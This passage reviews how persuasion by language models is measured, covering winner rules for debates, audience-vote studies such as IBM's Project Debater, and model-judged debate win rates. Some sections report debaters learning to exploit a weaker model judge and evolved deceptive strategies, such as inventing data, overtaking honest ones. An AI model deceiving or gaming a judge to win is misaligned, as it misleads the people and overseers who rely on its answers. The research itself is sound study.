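This is a good reason to simulate the persuadee, but it doesn't make the scores accurate. Nobody can check a simulated persuadee against people in the cases that most need one. A developer could check it on something harmless, such as a request for a charity donation, and hope that the result carries over. If the simulation already exaggerates the effect of a chat about plastic waste, there is little reason to trust its estimate of how many people would fall for a scam. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* gives the failures of simulated listeners as one reason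 the APE benchmark records only attempts to persuade.

Simulations can also narrow down what to test on people. Doudkin and colleagues used 15,000 simulated participants to choose four strategies from a longer list before recruiting anyone. That saved a lot of money, but the human study couldn't show whether the choice was right, because no real person saw the rejected strategies.

Training a persuader on simulated reactions is riskier than testing one on them. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) showed that reinforcement learning can make even small models score significantly higher in environments built from human persuasion data. When the reward comes from a simulated listener, the persuader will learn whatever sways that listener, including tactics that exploit habits no person shares. Its score could then keep rising while its effect on people stayed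 the same.

The objection about people doesn't apply when the real audience is another model. If a company lets its AI purchasing agent negotiate with a supplier's agent, it needs to know whether the supplier's agent can talk the purchasing agent into a bad deal. A simulated conversation is then close to the real negotiation, provided the test uses the company's model and instructions.

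## Rules for deciding which side won a debate

In a test with one persuader and one persuadee, the result can be how far the persuadee's opinion moved. A debate has two persuaders arguing opposite sides, and people usually want to know which of them won. Deciding that requires a winner definition, which is a rule agreed in advance for turning votes, opinions or statements into a verdict.

| Winner definition | Who wins |
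|---|---|
| Final share | The side with more supporters after the debate |
| Gain in share | The side whose share of the vote rose more |
| Undecided listeners won | The side that more of the undecided joined |
| Conversions | The side that took more listeners from the other side |
| More convincing arguments | The side that more voters say argued better |
| Opponent's change of mind | The debater whose opponent moved towards them |
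| Concession or withdrawal | The debater whose opponent accepts their opening claim or gives up their own |

The first five definitions depend on an audience and the last two on the opposing debater.

People often call the gain rule "Oxford-style". *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) describes its use at Intelligence Squared, a series of public debates. The organisers subtract each side's share of the live audience's vote before the debate from its share afterwards, and the side with the larger difference wins. In a debate on whether millennials "don't stand a chance", the side in favour gained 20 percentage points and the side against gained 5.

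Debates called "Oxford-style" don't all use the same rule for choosing a winner. *Oxford-style Debates in Telecommunication and Computer Science Education* (Niemiec, 2022) describes classroom debates in which either the audience or a few appointed judges decide the result. Anyone reporting that a model won an "Oxford-style debate" therefore needs to state how the organisers chose the winner.

### One debate with 100 listeners

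Suppose 100 people listen to a debate about taxing sugary drinks. Before it starts, 60 are for the tax, 25 are against it and 15 are undecided. Afterwards, 56 are for, 40 are against and 4 are undecided. The table shows where each group ended up.

| Before | For afterwards | Against afterwards | Undecided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (60) | 47 | 13 | 0 |
| Against (25) | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Undecided (15) | 9 | 2 | 4 |
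| Total | 56 | 40 | 4 |

Each side wins under two of the four rules that use these votes.

| Rule | For | Against | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final share | 56 | 40 | For |
| Gain in share | −4 | +15 | Against |
| Undecided listeners won | 9 | 2 | For |
| Conversions | 0 | 13 | Against |

The final share is a poor measure of persuasion because it mostly reflects who came to the debate. "For" would have won by 60 to 25 if nobody had spoken. The final share is the right number for predicting whether the room would approve the tax.

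Counting only the undecided makes sense for a campaign whose supporters are loyal. In this debate it ignores 85 of the 100 listeners, including the 13 who abandoned the winning side.

The gain rule counts everyone, but "for" can add at most 40 listeners, while "against" can add 75. One possible correction is to compare the share of available listeners that each side recruited. "For" recruited 9 of 40, or 22.5 per cent, and "against" recruited 15 of 75, or 20 per cent. This makes "for" the winner again, because the correction doesn't count the supporters that "for" lost.

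Organisers often publish only the totals, which are not enough to apply every rule. The same totals would result if all 15 undecided listeners had joined "against" and 4 supporters of the tax had become undecided. "Against" would have won the undecided by 15 to 0, and nobody would have switched directly from one side to the other. Publishing the full table of movements lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

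Voters can also manipulate the gain rule. Ten supporters of the tax could have made "for" the winner by pretending to oppose it in the first vote. The number of supporters would then have appeared to rise by 6, from 50 to 56, and the number of opponents by 5, from 35 to 40.

Even honest votes don't show which speaker caused the change in opinion. "Against" may have gained 15 points because its speaker argued well or because the speaker for the tax argued badly. Researchers who want to compare two models can have each argue both sides, against several opponents, before similar audiences.

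### What public votes show

The choice of rule matters in real debates too. Education Week (2014) covered a debate about the Common Core, a set of school standards in the United States. Before the debate, 50 per cent of the audience supported the standards, 13 per cent opposed them and 37 per cent were undecided. Afterwards the figures were 67, 27 and 6 per cent. Supporters won under the gain rule by 17 points to 14. However, opposition more than doubled while support grew by about a third, so a rule based on relative growth would have reversed the result. The reporter, who watched online, thought the opponents argued slightly better.

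Drutman's *How to win at Intelligence Squared US* (2022) analyzed votes from the series and found that unpopular positions tended to gain support and popular ones to lose it. A debater who wants to win under the gain rule should therefore prefer the unpopular side. The pattern was strongest for technology and science, and much weaker for economics and politics.

The votes seem to reflect something that happens during the debates. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* reports that laughter and applause for each side were related to the result. This is modest support, since the same audience laughs, claps and votes. *Winning on the Merits* (2017), which also studies Intelligence Squared, found that winning sides tend to steer the discussion towards topics that are strong for them and weak for their opponents.

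It is also hard to tell from a vote what worked, because the audience gives one verdict on the whole debate, and the average debate in that study had about 255 speaking turns and 17,500 words. A researcher who used the result to label each speech would label even the winner's weakest speech as persuasive.

### The Project Debater vote

The best-known test of a machine under the gain rule took place in San Francisco on 11 February 2019. IBM's Project Debater, in development since 2012, argued that governments should subsidise preschool. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championships. Each had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a two-minute closing statement.

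Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, report that 79 per cent of the audience supported subsidies beforehand and 13 per cent opposed them. Support then fell by 17 points to 62 per cent, according to WRAL TechWire's *How long will it be before an Artificial Intelligence can beat a human at debating?*

VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world-class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) described the vote as an apparent draw, reporting that 17 per cent of those against the motion and 17 per cent of those in favour had changed their minds. The two figures more likely describe the same 17-point shift, in which support fell and opposition rose from 13 to 30 per cent. If 17 per cent of each camp had switched sides, support would have fallen only to about 68 per cent.

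On these figures, the undecided made up 8 per cent of the audience both before and after the debate.

| Question | Project Debater | Natarajan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote afterwards | 62% | About 30% |
| Change in share | −17 points | About +17 points |
| Who better enriched your knowledge? | Over 50% | About 20% |

Natarajan won under the gain rule. Fortune (2019) reported that the audience gave him the victory, and Business Standard's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* reported that IBM conceded defeat. Project Debater would have won easily if the winner had been the side with the larger share of the final vote.

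Natarajan must also have won on conversions. His side grew by about 17 points, and at most 8 of those could have come from the undecided. Supporters of subsidies who switched to his side must therefore have outnumbered opponents who switched to the machine's side by at least 9 per cent of the audience. The totals don't show which side won over more of the undecided.

IBM added the question about knowledge. Noam Slonim, who led the project, said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the machine did significantly better than its human opponents on this question in almost all of their debates. But people can learn a lot from a speaker and still reject the conclusion, as many in San Francisco seem to have done.

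Slonim and colleagues later wrote that there is "no single agreed-upon metric with which to determine a debate winner". They accept that votes before and after a debate can determine the winner, but object that an unbalanced first vote puts a greater burden on the side that starts ahead. In the debate with Natarajan, Project Debater could win over at most 21 per cent of the audience, compared with 87 per cent for Natarajan. They add that personal opinions and other factors affect the votes, and that it is hard to assemble a large, impartial audience even once.

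The objection about the burden is fair. Having little room to gain support could have kept the machine's gain small, but it can't by itself explain why support fell by 17 points.

Careless voting could have contributed to the fall. Suppose nobody changed their mind, but a tenth of the audience filled in the second ballot at random. Support would have dropped from 79 to about 74 per cent, and opposition would have risen from 13 to 15. The unpopular side would have won, but the shift would have been far smaller than the one in San Francisco. The tendency that Drutman found is also weak for economic and political topics such as this one. Natarajan probably did persuade a good part of the audience, though a second debate with the sides swapped would have helped to show how much of the shift was due to the debater and how much to the motion.

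Because live debates were hard to repeat, Slonim and colleagues evaluated Project Debater mainly with ratings. For each of 78 motions, 20 crowd workers read an opening speech by Project Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert and a second speech by Project Debater. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the first speaker was giving "a decent performance". The average rating was at least 4 for 50 of the motions (64 per cent).

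As a control, the researchers replaced the machine's second speech with one it had written for a different motion. The scores fell significantly, so the workers were paying some attention to relevance. Such ratings are a reasonable way to track whether a system is improving, but they don't determine a winner, since the workers never rated the opponent. These results all come from a system that predates modern language models, so they show how the rules work but are little evidence of what current AI can do.

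### Votes for the better arguments

Audience members can also name a winner without reporting their own opinion of the motion. On debate.org, users voted on which side "made more convincing arguments". Li, Durmus and Cardie (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion*, used this vote to define the winner. They preferred it to ChangeMyView's deltas because a larger audience decides the outcome.

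Under this rule, voters can say that the side they disagree with argued better, so a debater can win by a large margin without changing anyone's position.

Li and colleagues dropped ties and debates decided by a single vote. They treated a margin of two votes as significant because debates had eight votes on average. That threshold is too low, because if eight people voted by tossing coins, one side would win by two or more votes in 73 per cent of debates. Many of the winners in the data may therefore have won only because of who happened to vote.

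The labels still contain some information. A program that used the text and the structure of the arguments picked the winner in 77 per cent of the 2,606 remaining debates, compared with 63 per cent for always naming the side that won more often. But the researchers had removed most of the close debates, so we can't tell from this data how well the program would do on them.

### When the opponent is the persuadee

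Some experiments have no audience. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), the person to be persuaded was the opponent. The study had 900 participants in 600 online debates, each lasting about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5. The software then randomly assigned them to argue for or against it, whatever they believed, and they rated their agreement again after the debate.

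Salvi and colleagues converted each rating, *A*, into agreement with the opponent's side:

agreement with opponent = *A* if the participant argued against the proposition

agreement with opponent = 6 − *A* if the participant argued for it

If someone arguing for uniforms drops from 4 to 3, their score on the converted scale rises from 2 to 3, which counts as a one-point success for the opponent. So does a rise from 2 to 3 by someone arguing against uniforms.

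Under this rule, a debate between two people can have two winners or none, because each person's opinion can move towards the other's or away from it. When the opponent was GPT-4, the researchers measured only the person's opinion, so they could tell whether GPT-4 had persuaded the person but not the reverse.

The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table compares each type of opponent with a human who did not have this information. A positive figure means higher odds that the participant agreed more strongly with the opponent's side after the debate, adjusting for their starting opinion.

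| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81 per cent increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. If 40 per cent of people would end up on the opponent's side after debating a human, the estimate implies that about 55 per cent would after debating GPT-4 with access to their personal information. The confidence interval runs from about 46 to 63 per cent.

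Salvi and colleagues also express the result as GPT-4 being more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time, leaving out cases where they were equally persuasive. This matches the odds converted to a probability, 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. The figure compares people who debated GPT-4 with other people who debated a human. It is not a win rate in debates between GPT-4 and humans, because no audience chose between the two.

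The most widely repeated conclusion, that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive, now has weaker support. The original paper reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the information (*P* = 0.04). Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) corrected a calculation error and changed this to *P* = 0.07. The estimated advantage is 48.7 per cent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. GPT-4 with personal information still beat the human opponents, but the experiment doesn't establish that the information was the reason.

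A comparison between persuaders can also hide that most of them failed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, people who debated another human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position. Those who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal information moved an average of 0.14 points towards its position. On average, people also moved away from the other two types of opponent. Much of the model's advantage therefore came from not pushing people further away.

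The design may have caused some of that backlash. Participants wrote their own arguments before reading their opponent's, and Salvi and colleagues suggest that people partly persuaded themselves. If so, the final rating combines the effect of the opponent with the effect of arguing for a side. Comparisons between types of opponent are still mostly sound as long as people argue equally hard against each type, but the ratings don't measure how persuasive the same arguments would be to someone who only read them.

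Human persuaders might also do worse when defending a view they don't hold. Salvi and colleagues checked this by keeping only opponents who argued for what they believed. GPT-4's advantage when it had personal information was still significant, at 122.8 per cent, but the interval ran from 6.2 to 367.3 per cent. Insincerity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the size of the advantage remains very uncertain.

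### How far people moved and how many moved

A rule based on the opponent's change of mind can count the size of the change or only whether it happened. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) reported both in *Tailored Truths*. Their 33 participants each had four debates with GPT-4o-mini and read two fixed texts, one by a person and one by the model. Participants who had an opinion argued for it, and the model always took the other side. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after.

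In one type of debate the model had no special instructions, while in the others it used personal information, statistics it was allowed to invent, or both. When it used both, three copies of the model discussed each reply in private before sending it.

| What the participant met | Average change, in points | Share who moved the intended way |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, both methods | 1.15 | 51.0% |
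| Text by a person | 0.83 | 32.1% |
| Debate, invented statistics | 0.82 | 43.5% |
| Debate, no special instructions | 0.78 | 42.7% |
| Text by GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 45.9% |
| Debate, personal information | 0.48 | 34.0% |

The human texts ranked second by average change but last by the share of people they persuaded. They seem to have changed some readers' views much more than the model's texts did. The two largest changes in the study, of five points each, were in people who had read a human text.

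Those two people strongly affect the ranking. With 33 readers, each five-point change adds about 0.15 to the average. If neither had changed, the human texts would have averaged about 0.53 and ranked fifth out of six. Most of the ranking could be noise anyway, since the margins of error are about 0.46 points for the averages and 17 percentage points for the shares.

Counting everyone who moves in the intended direction, however little, ignores people who move the other way. A persuader who moves 40 per cent of people up a point and 40 per cent down a point has an average effect of zero, but scores the same 40 per cent as one who moves 40 per cent up and nobody down. Neither this count nor the average effect is right for every purpose. A campaign that needs a majority may care how many people switch between against and for, which neither measure shows.

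Timm and colleagues let participants argue for their own opinion because that is closer to a real argument online. They acknowledge the drawback that participants had to keep defending their original position even if they had begun to doubt it, and may have thought of new reasons for it along the way.

### Winning by concession

Formal systems avoid opinion surveys by treating a debate as a game with legal moves. Henry Prakken published one such system, for persuasion dialogues, in 2006. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* describes PERSUASIO, a platform that uses Prakken's system to decide who wins debates between people and language models.

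Each debater has a public list of commitments, which are the statements they have put forward or accepted and have not withdrawn. Debaters can make six types of move.

| Move | What it does | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Adds a statement to the speaker's commitments | Ask why, claim the opposite, concede, question |
| Why | Asks for a reason | Give reasons, make a supporting claim, retract |
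| Since | Adds reasons to the speaker's commitments | Ask why, concede or question one of the reasons |
| Question | Asks where the other debater stands | Claim the statement or its opposite, retract |
| Concede | Adds the opponent's statement to the speaker's commitments | None |
| Retract | Removes a statement from the speaker's commitments | None |

Suppose Anna opens by claiming that cities should tax sugary drinks, and Ben claims they should not. Ben asks why, and Anna answers that such taxes reduce sales. Ben can concede that sales fall and keep arguing, perhaps by claiming that people buy other sweet things instead. He loses only if he accepts Anna's opening claim or withdraws his own.

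On PERSUASIO, a language model labels each sentence as one of these moves and updates the commitments. It also checks whether a statement means the same as an earlier one, since people rarely repeat themselves word for word. A debate ends in a draw if nobody has won after 40 turns. Debates with a human participant also have a 30-minute limit, after which they end in a draw.

The researchers call the resulting ranking "logical", which is a little misleading. The platform checks whether debaters follow the rules and whether one of them gives up, but not whether their reasons are true or support the conclusion. A debater with very poor arguments can still get a draw by refusing to concede.

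### The formal ranking and the crowd's ranking

PERSUASIO's developers used it to run 192 debates among 22 debaters. Thirteen were computer science students. The other nine were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three configurations: the model alone, a multi-agent version in which copies of the model drafted and selected sentences, and one that also retrieved examples from a database of political arguments. Of the debates, 144 were between models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between students.

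For the crowd's ranking, 3,234 people read pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and said in which excerpt Speaker A had argued more persuasively. Speaker A took the same political side in both excerpts. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 pairs, for a total of 9,702 judgements. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model to produce one ranking from the formal results and another from the crowd's choices, counting a draw as half a win for each debater.

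The top nine model configurations in the crowd's ranking placed between 2nd and 14th in the formal ranking. The table shows six of the debaters.

| Debater | Crowd's ranking | Formal ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-agent with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

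The paper says that students took six of the top ten formal places, but its own table lists only five: first, sixth, seventh, ninth and tenth. Students also took the bottom eight places. The average model configuration ranked 5th with the crowd and 8th formally, while the average student ranked 16th with the crowd and about 14th formally. So the best students could compete with the models under the formal rule, but the models did better as a group.

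The paper measures the difference between the rankings in three ways. The Kendall distance is 0.381, meaning that the rankings disagree about which debater is better in 88 of 231 pairs (38 per cent). The footrule distance, which adds up how many places each debater moves between rankings, is 0.504 of its maximum, an average of about 5.5 places per debater. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.410, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

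For comparison, two random rankings of 22 debaters would on average put about half the pairs in a different order, and a debater's position would differ by about 7.3 places. By the Kendall measure, random rankings would match at least as well as these two about one time in sixteen. The two rankings therefore clearly differ, and there is only weak evidence that they are related. The researchers did not test for significance and describe the study as exploratory.

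Readers often disagreed about individual excerpts (alpha = 0.188), but with 42 judgements for every pair of debaters, the overall ranking of the debaters was fairly stable. Right-leaning readers supplied 14 per cent of the judgements, yet they disagreed with the full crowd about only 11 per cent of pairs.

The formal ranking is based on much less evidence. The students averaged fewer than five debates each, compared with 36 for each model configuration, so Student 10's first place depends on only a few results. Many pairs of debaters never met. Mistral Medium on its own came second without debating any humans, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from its position.

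All the debates were about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Some students said they were unfamiliar with the difference between the left-wing and right-wing positions they had to represent. They might have done better on a subject they knew.

The most serious problem is that a model lost when it judged that its own concession or withdrawal should end the debate. The ranking therefore depends partly on how readily each model admits defeat, and a model that admits it easily could lose to one with worse arguments. The instructions may have made this worse, because those for the multi-agent versions described conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves.

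The two rankings may also differ because the crowd saw four turns, while a formal win could depend on a concession many turns later. The researchers propose comparing the debaters' own verdicts with those of an independent judge, which would at least show how many of the formal wins depended on one side's readiness to concede.

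## Letting a model judge the debate

On PERSUASIO, a language model could lose a debate by giving in too easily. Most automated debates instead have a separate judge decide the winner. The judge is usually another language model, which can read thousands of transcripts at little cost. Two models defend opposing answers to a question for a fixed number of rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer, and researchers use the share of debates a model wins to measure its persuasiveness.

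The judge in these tests is also the target of persuasion, since the debaters are trying to win its vote. But the score usually doesn't account for which answer the judge would have picked without the debate, so a debater gets as much credit for defending that answer as for getting the judge to switch to another.

### Win rates and ratings

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, introduced this measure because they wanted to compare debaters on questions without an answer key. Suppose *D*₁ defends the first answer to each of *N* questions, *D*₂ defends the second, and *J* is the judge. The win rate of *D*₁ is

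ω(*D*₁, *D*₂, *J*) = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ 1[*J* picks *D*₁'s answer to question *i*]

The bracket counts as 1 when the judge picks that answer and 0 otherwise, so this is debates won divided by debates held. The formula includes the judge because another judge may score the same debaters differently. When Khan and colleagues used a different judge, some of their 20 debaters changed places in the ranking.

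One answer is often easier to defend than the other, so the debaters swap answers and argue again. A debater's score is the average of its win rates in the two rounds. In this invented example, *D*₁ defends the easier answer to all 100 questions in the first round and the harder one in the second.

| Situation | *D*₁ has the easier answer | *D*₁ has the harder answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
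| The debaters are equally good | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| *D*₁ is better | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| The easier answer always wins | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Without the swap, the first *D*₁ would seem much better than an equally good opponent. Swapping can't fix the case in the last row, where the judge picks the easier answer regardless of who defends it. Every debater then scores 50 per cent, so a real difference in skill doesn't show in the scores.

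With many debaters, researchers often turn the win rates into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If the debaters' ratings are *E*₁ and *E*₂, then

average win rate of *D*₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64 per cent of debates, and a 400-point lead to winning 91 per cent. These ratings use the Bradley–Terry model in different units, so they have no natural zero either. Khan and colleagues set Claude 2.1's rating to zero and measured the other models relative to it.

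### Winning and being right

Khan and colleagues did have an answer key, which they used to check what the win rate measured. Their questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. To measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, they had two copies of the same model debate each other, so that neither side had the better debater.

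| Help the judge received | Accuracy of the model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two models debating | 76% | 88% |

Debaters with higher ratings also led the judge to the correct answer more often. More persuasive debaters gained more from arguing for the correct answer. But when one model argued alone, with no opponent to rebut it, the judge's accuracy fell as that model became more persuasive.

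The judge's accuracy also depended on evidence it could trust. A program marked which quotations really came from the story, and accuracy fell when debaters had to argue without quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a tool, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct.

Even in a debate that generally favours the truth, a strong debater can win with a false answer. If one debater is rated 200 points above another, and having the correct answer adds 100 points to either debater's rating, the stronger debater is still favoured by 100 points when defending the false answer against the correct one.

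| Who defends the correct answer | Advantage of the correct side | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equal debaters | 100 points | 64% |
| The stronger debater | 300 points | 85% |
| The weaker debater | −100 points | 36% |

The stronger debater wins 85 per cent of the time with the correct answer and 64 per cent with the wrong one, for a win rate of about 74 per cent. A tester needs an answer key to separate the first two figures, because the overall win rate counts a win by a better misleading argument the same as a win by a better argument. Judge accuracy in debates between equally strong debaters, here 64 per cent, doesn't reveal the problem either.

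Debaters with the right answer may also win partly because models are reluctant to defend wrong ones. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, and the researchers reduced this by rewording the prompts and choosing the most plausible wrong answers. A model without this reluctance might lose less often when assigned the wrong answer.

### What later debates found

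Later results have been less consistent, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. When the debaters have no information that the judge lacks, debate doesn't consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly. Training debaters against a weaker model judge has raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

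Their own experiment recorded each judge's answer both before and after the debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about little-known science and technology, one true and one false. Human judges improved from 41 to 58 per cent correct. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though this change was not statistically significant.

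The GPT-5.2 result shows why the first answer matters: a win rate alone can overstate persuasion. GPT-5.2 would have picked the true statement 85 per cent of the time without the debates. The debater with the true statement won 90 per cent of the time, so the debates improved the model's accuracy by only about 5 percentage points.

### Arguing for and against one's own opinion

The judge's opinion is harder to separate from the debaters' skill when a question has no correct answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their opinions and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same when the wording changed. The models then debated each other, sometimes defending their own opinion and sometimes the opposite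 one. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

When both sides wrote at the same time, OpenAI's o3 won 61 per cent of its debates against Claude Sonnet 4, 69 per cent against GPT-4o and 80 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own opinions. Carro and colleagues think this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

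Another explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. One question was whether a court judge should accept a bribe, and all five models may well have agreed on the answer. A debater arguing for its own opinion would then also be arguing for the judge's. Swapping sides makes the overall ratings fairer, but it doesn't remove this advantage when researchers compare a model's results for and against its own opinion.

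The judge's verdicts were very consistent. For each question, the researchers calculated how often the judge picked its more frequent choice across all the debates. The last column shows what coin tosses would give on average, which is above 50 per cent because one side usually comes out ahead by chance.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average agreement | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model arguing alone | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
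| Debaters taking turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debaters writing at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior opinions probably played a substantial part in the results. That's plausible, but the figures would look the same if one side of each question had the better case. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the researchers didn't ask the judge for its opinion before the debates.

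Because the judge's opinion might affect who won, the researchers also compared individual arguments. GPT-5-chat read two arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own opinion and one against it. It tended to rate the argument against the model's opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If GPT-5-chat shared the debaters' opinions, that should have pushed its ratings the other way, so its own opinion is unlikely to explain the result.

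Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying can in people. The difference may also come from the instructions. The prompt for the debate judge asked for "the right stance", while GPT-5-chat was asked to compare the quality of the arguments. As with audience votes, these two questions can have different answers, so researchers who want to measure debating skill should choose the judge's question carefully.

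### Selecting strategies that win

Developers who use win rates to improve a model need to know what selecting on them will favour. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, tested this by evolving instructions for debaters. They started with 35 short instructions in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception (for example, "You invent data").

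Debaters following different instructions met in a tournament, again on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. In most families, a language model then replaced the lower-rated half of the instructions with new ones based on the rest. This happened 20 times. Qwen 2.5 models played every role. For comparison, Reedi and colleagues ran a version that selected *pairs* of instructions for helping the judge find the correct answer.

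In the run the paper describes in detail, rational strategies improved fastest, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. In another run, strategies with higher ratings also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. That correlation comes from the smallest model and ten questions, and it includes a family of strategies that the researchers had selected for losing, which could inflate it.

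Deceptive strategies can win more debates even if higher ratings go with more accurate verdicts. Reedi and colleagues measured accuracy with both debaters using the same strategy, so a deceptive debater faced an equally deceptive opponent. A deceptive debater might mislead the judge far more often against a less skilled honest debater. Reedi and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for persuasion can encourage deception and say that this kind of selection should not be used alone.

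The paper's headline result is that selecting for persuasion reduced overfitting by up to 13.94 percentage points compared with selecting for truth. Overfitting means doing well on the training questions but worse on new ones, and it was measured as training accuracy minus test accuracy. The largest reduction came from a run with only three training questions and three test questions. With 100 of each, the same model's gap was −0.4 points when selecting for persuasion and 0.2 when selecting for truth.

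Across all model sizes and numbers of questions, persuasion had the smaller gap in 10 of 12 comparisons. Selection for persuasion never uses the correct answers, so it can't overfit to them directly, which makes this result less surprising. A strategy that does equally badly on old and new questions has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't mean high accuracy. The more useful finding is that the persuasive strategies often matched or beat the truth-seeking ones on new questions.

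Reedi and colleagues also report that evolution raised the average rating by 32 per cent over simply generating many strategies, from 412 to 544. That percentage depends on the arbitrary starting rating of 400. The meaningful figure is the 132-point difference, which on a shared scale corresponds to winning about 68 per cent of debates.

### Adding up several criteria

A judge can also score each side on several criteria and name the side with the higher total as the winner. *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses six criteria. A model rates emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance from 0 to 1. The fifth score is the share of a debater's factual claims that a model finds true after searching the web. The sixth is the share of the debater's conclusions that follow from the reasons given, once a model has translated them into formal logic.

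Wang and colleagues chose both the criteria and the weights. Their published totals match a plain average of the six scores, so the four ratings of presentation and relevance make up two thirds of the total, and facts and logic make up the other third. Two of the models they trained, based on Phi-3.5 and Qwen 2.5, show how much this choice matters.

| Weight on facts and logic | Phi-based model | Qwen-based model |
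|---|---|---|
| One third (as published) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| One half | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Two thirds | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The Phi-based model wins with the published weights because it scored 0.83 on the first four criteria, compared with 0.73 for the Qwen-based model. The Qwen-based model scored higher on facts and logic, 0.75 to 0.65. Splitting "clarity" into two criteria would also have changed the weights, even if nobody meant to make clarity more important.

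To check the scores, three people with debating experience rated 200 debate performances on the same six criteria. The automated totals correlated with theirs at 0.64, compared with 0.39 for an earlier system called Debatrix. This is good evidence that a model can apply the criteria roughly as people do, but not that the criteria are the right ones, because the raters used the same list. In a better test, on 100 debates between people, the totals predicted the winners with less error than Debatrix or GPT-4 did.

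One weakness of the score for facts as a measure of persuasion is that it ignores how many claims a debater makes. A debater who makes one true claim gets 1.00, while a debater who makes 19 true claims and one false one gets 0.95. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the *number* of claims was closely correlated with how far people changed their minds, so the debater with the lower score might well persuade more people.

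### What else sways a model judge

Model judges also respond to things that have little to do with the arguments. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) measured the effect of having the last word. GPT-3.5 judged about 1,300 debates from debate.org, chosen so that each side won about half the time whether or not it spoke last. A judge that ignored speaking order should therefore have picked the "pro" side about equally often in both columns below.

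| Labels for the pro and con sides | Picked pro when pro spoke last | Picked pro when con spoke last |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 61% | 33% |
| P and C | 62% | 29% |
| Pro and Con | 65% | 37% |
| 1 and −1 | 37% | 11% |

Speaking last gave a side an advantage of 26 to 34 percentage points. GPT-3.5 also strongly preferred whichever side was labelled "−1". When the researchers asked it to name the loser instead of the winner, its accuracy on a separate sample fell from 82 to 38 per cent, while GPT-4's fell only from 84 to 81 per cent. These models are old, so the figures are a reason to test a current judge for bias but can't be used to estimate how biased it is.

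Comparing a model's verdicts with human votes may not expose a bias towards the last speaker, because that bias can make the model look more accurate. In the original debate.org data, always naming the last speaker as the winner matched the audience's vote 68 per cent of the time.

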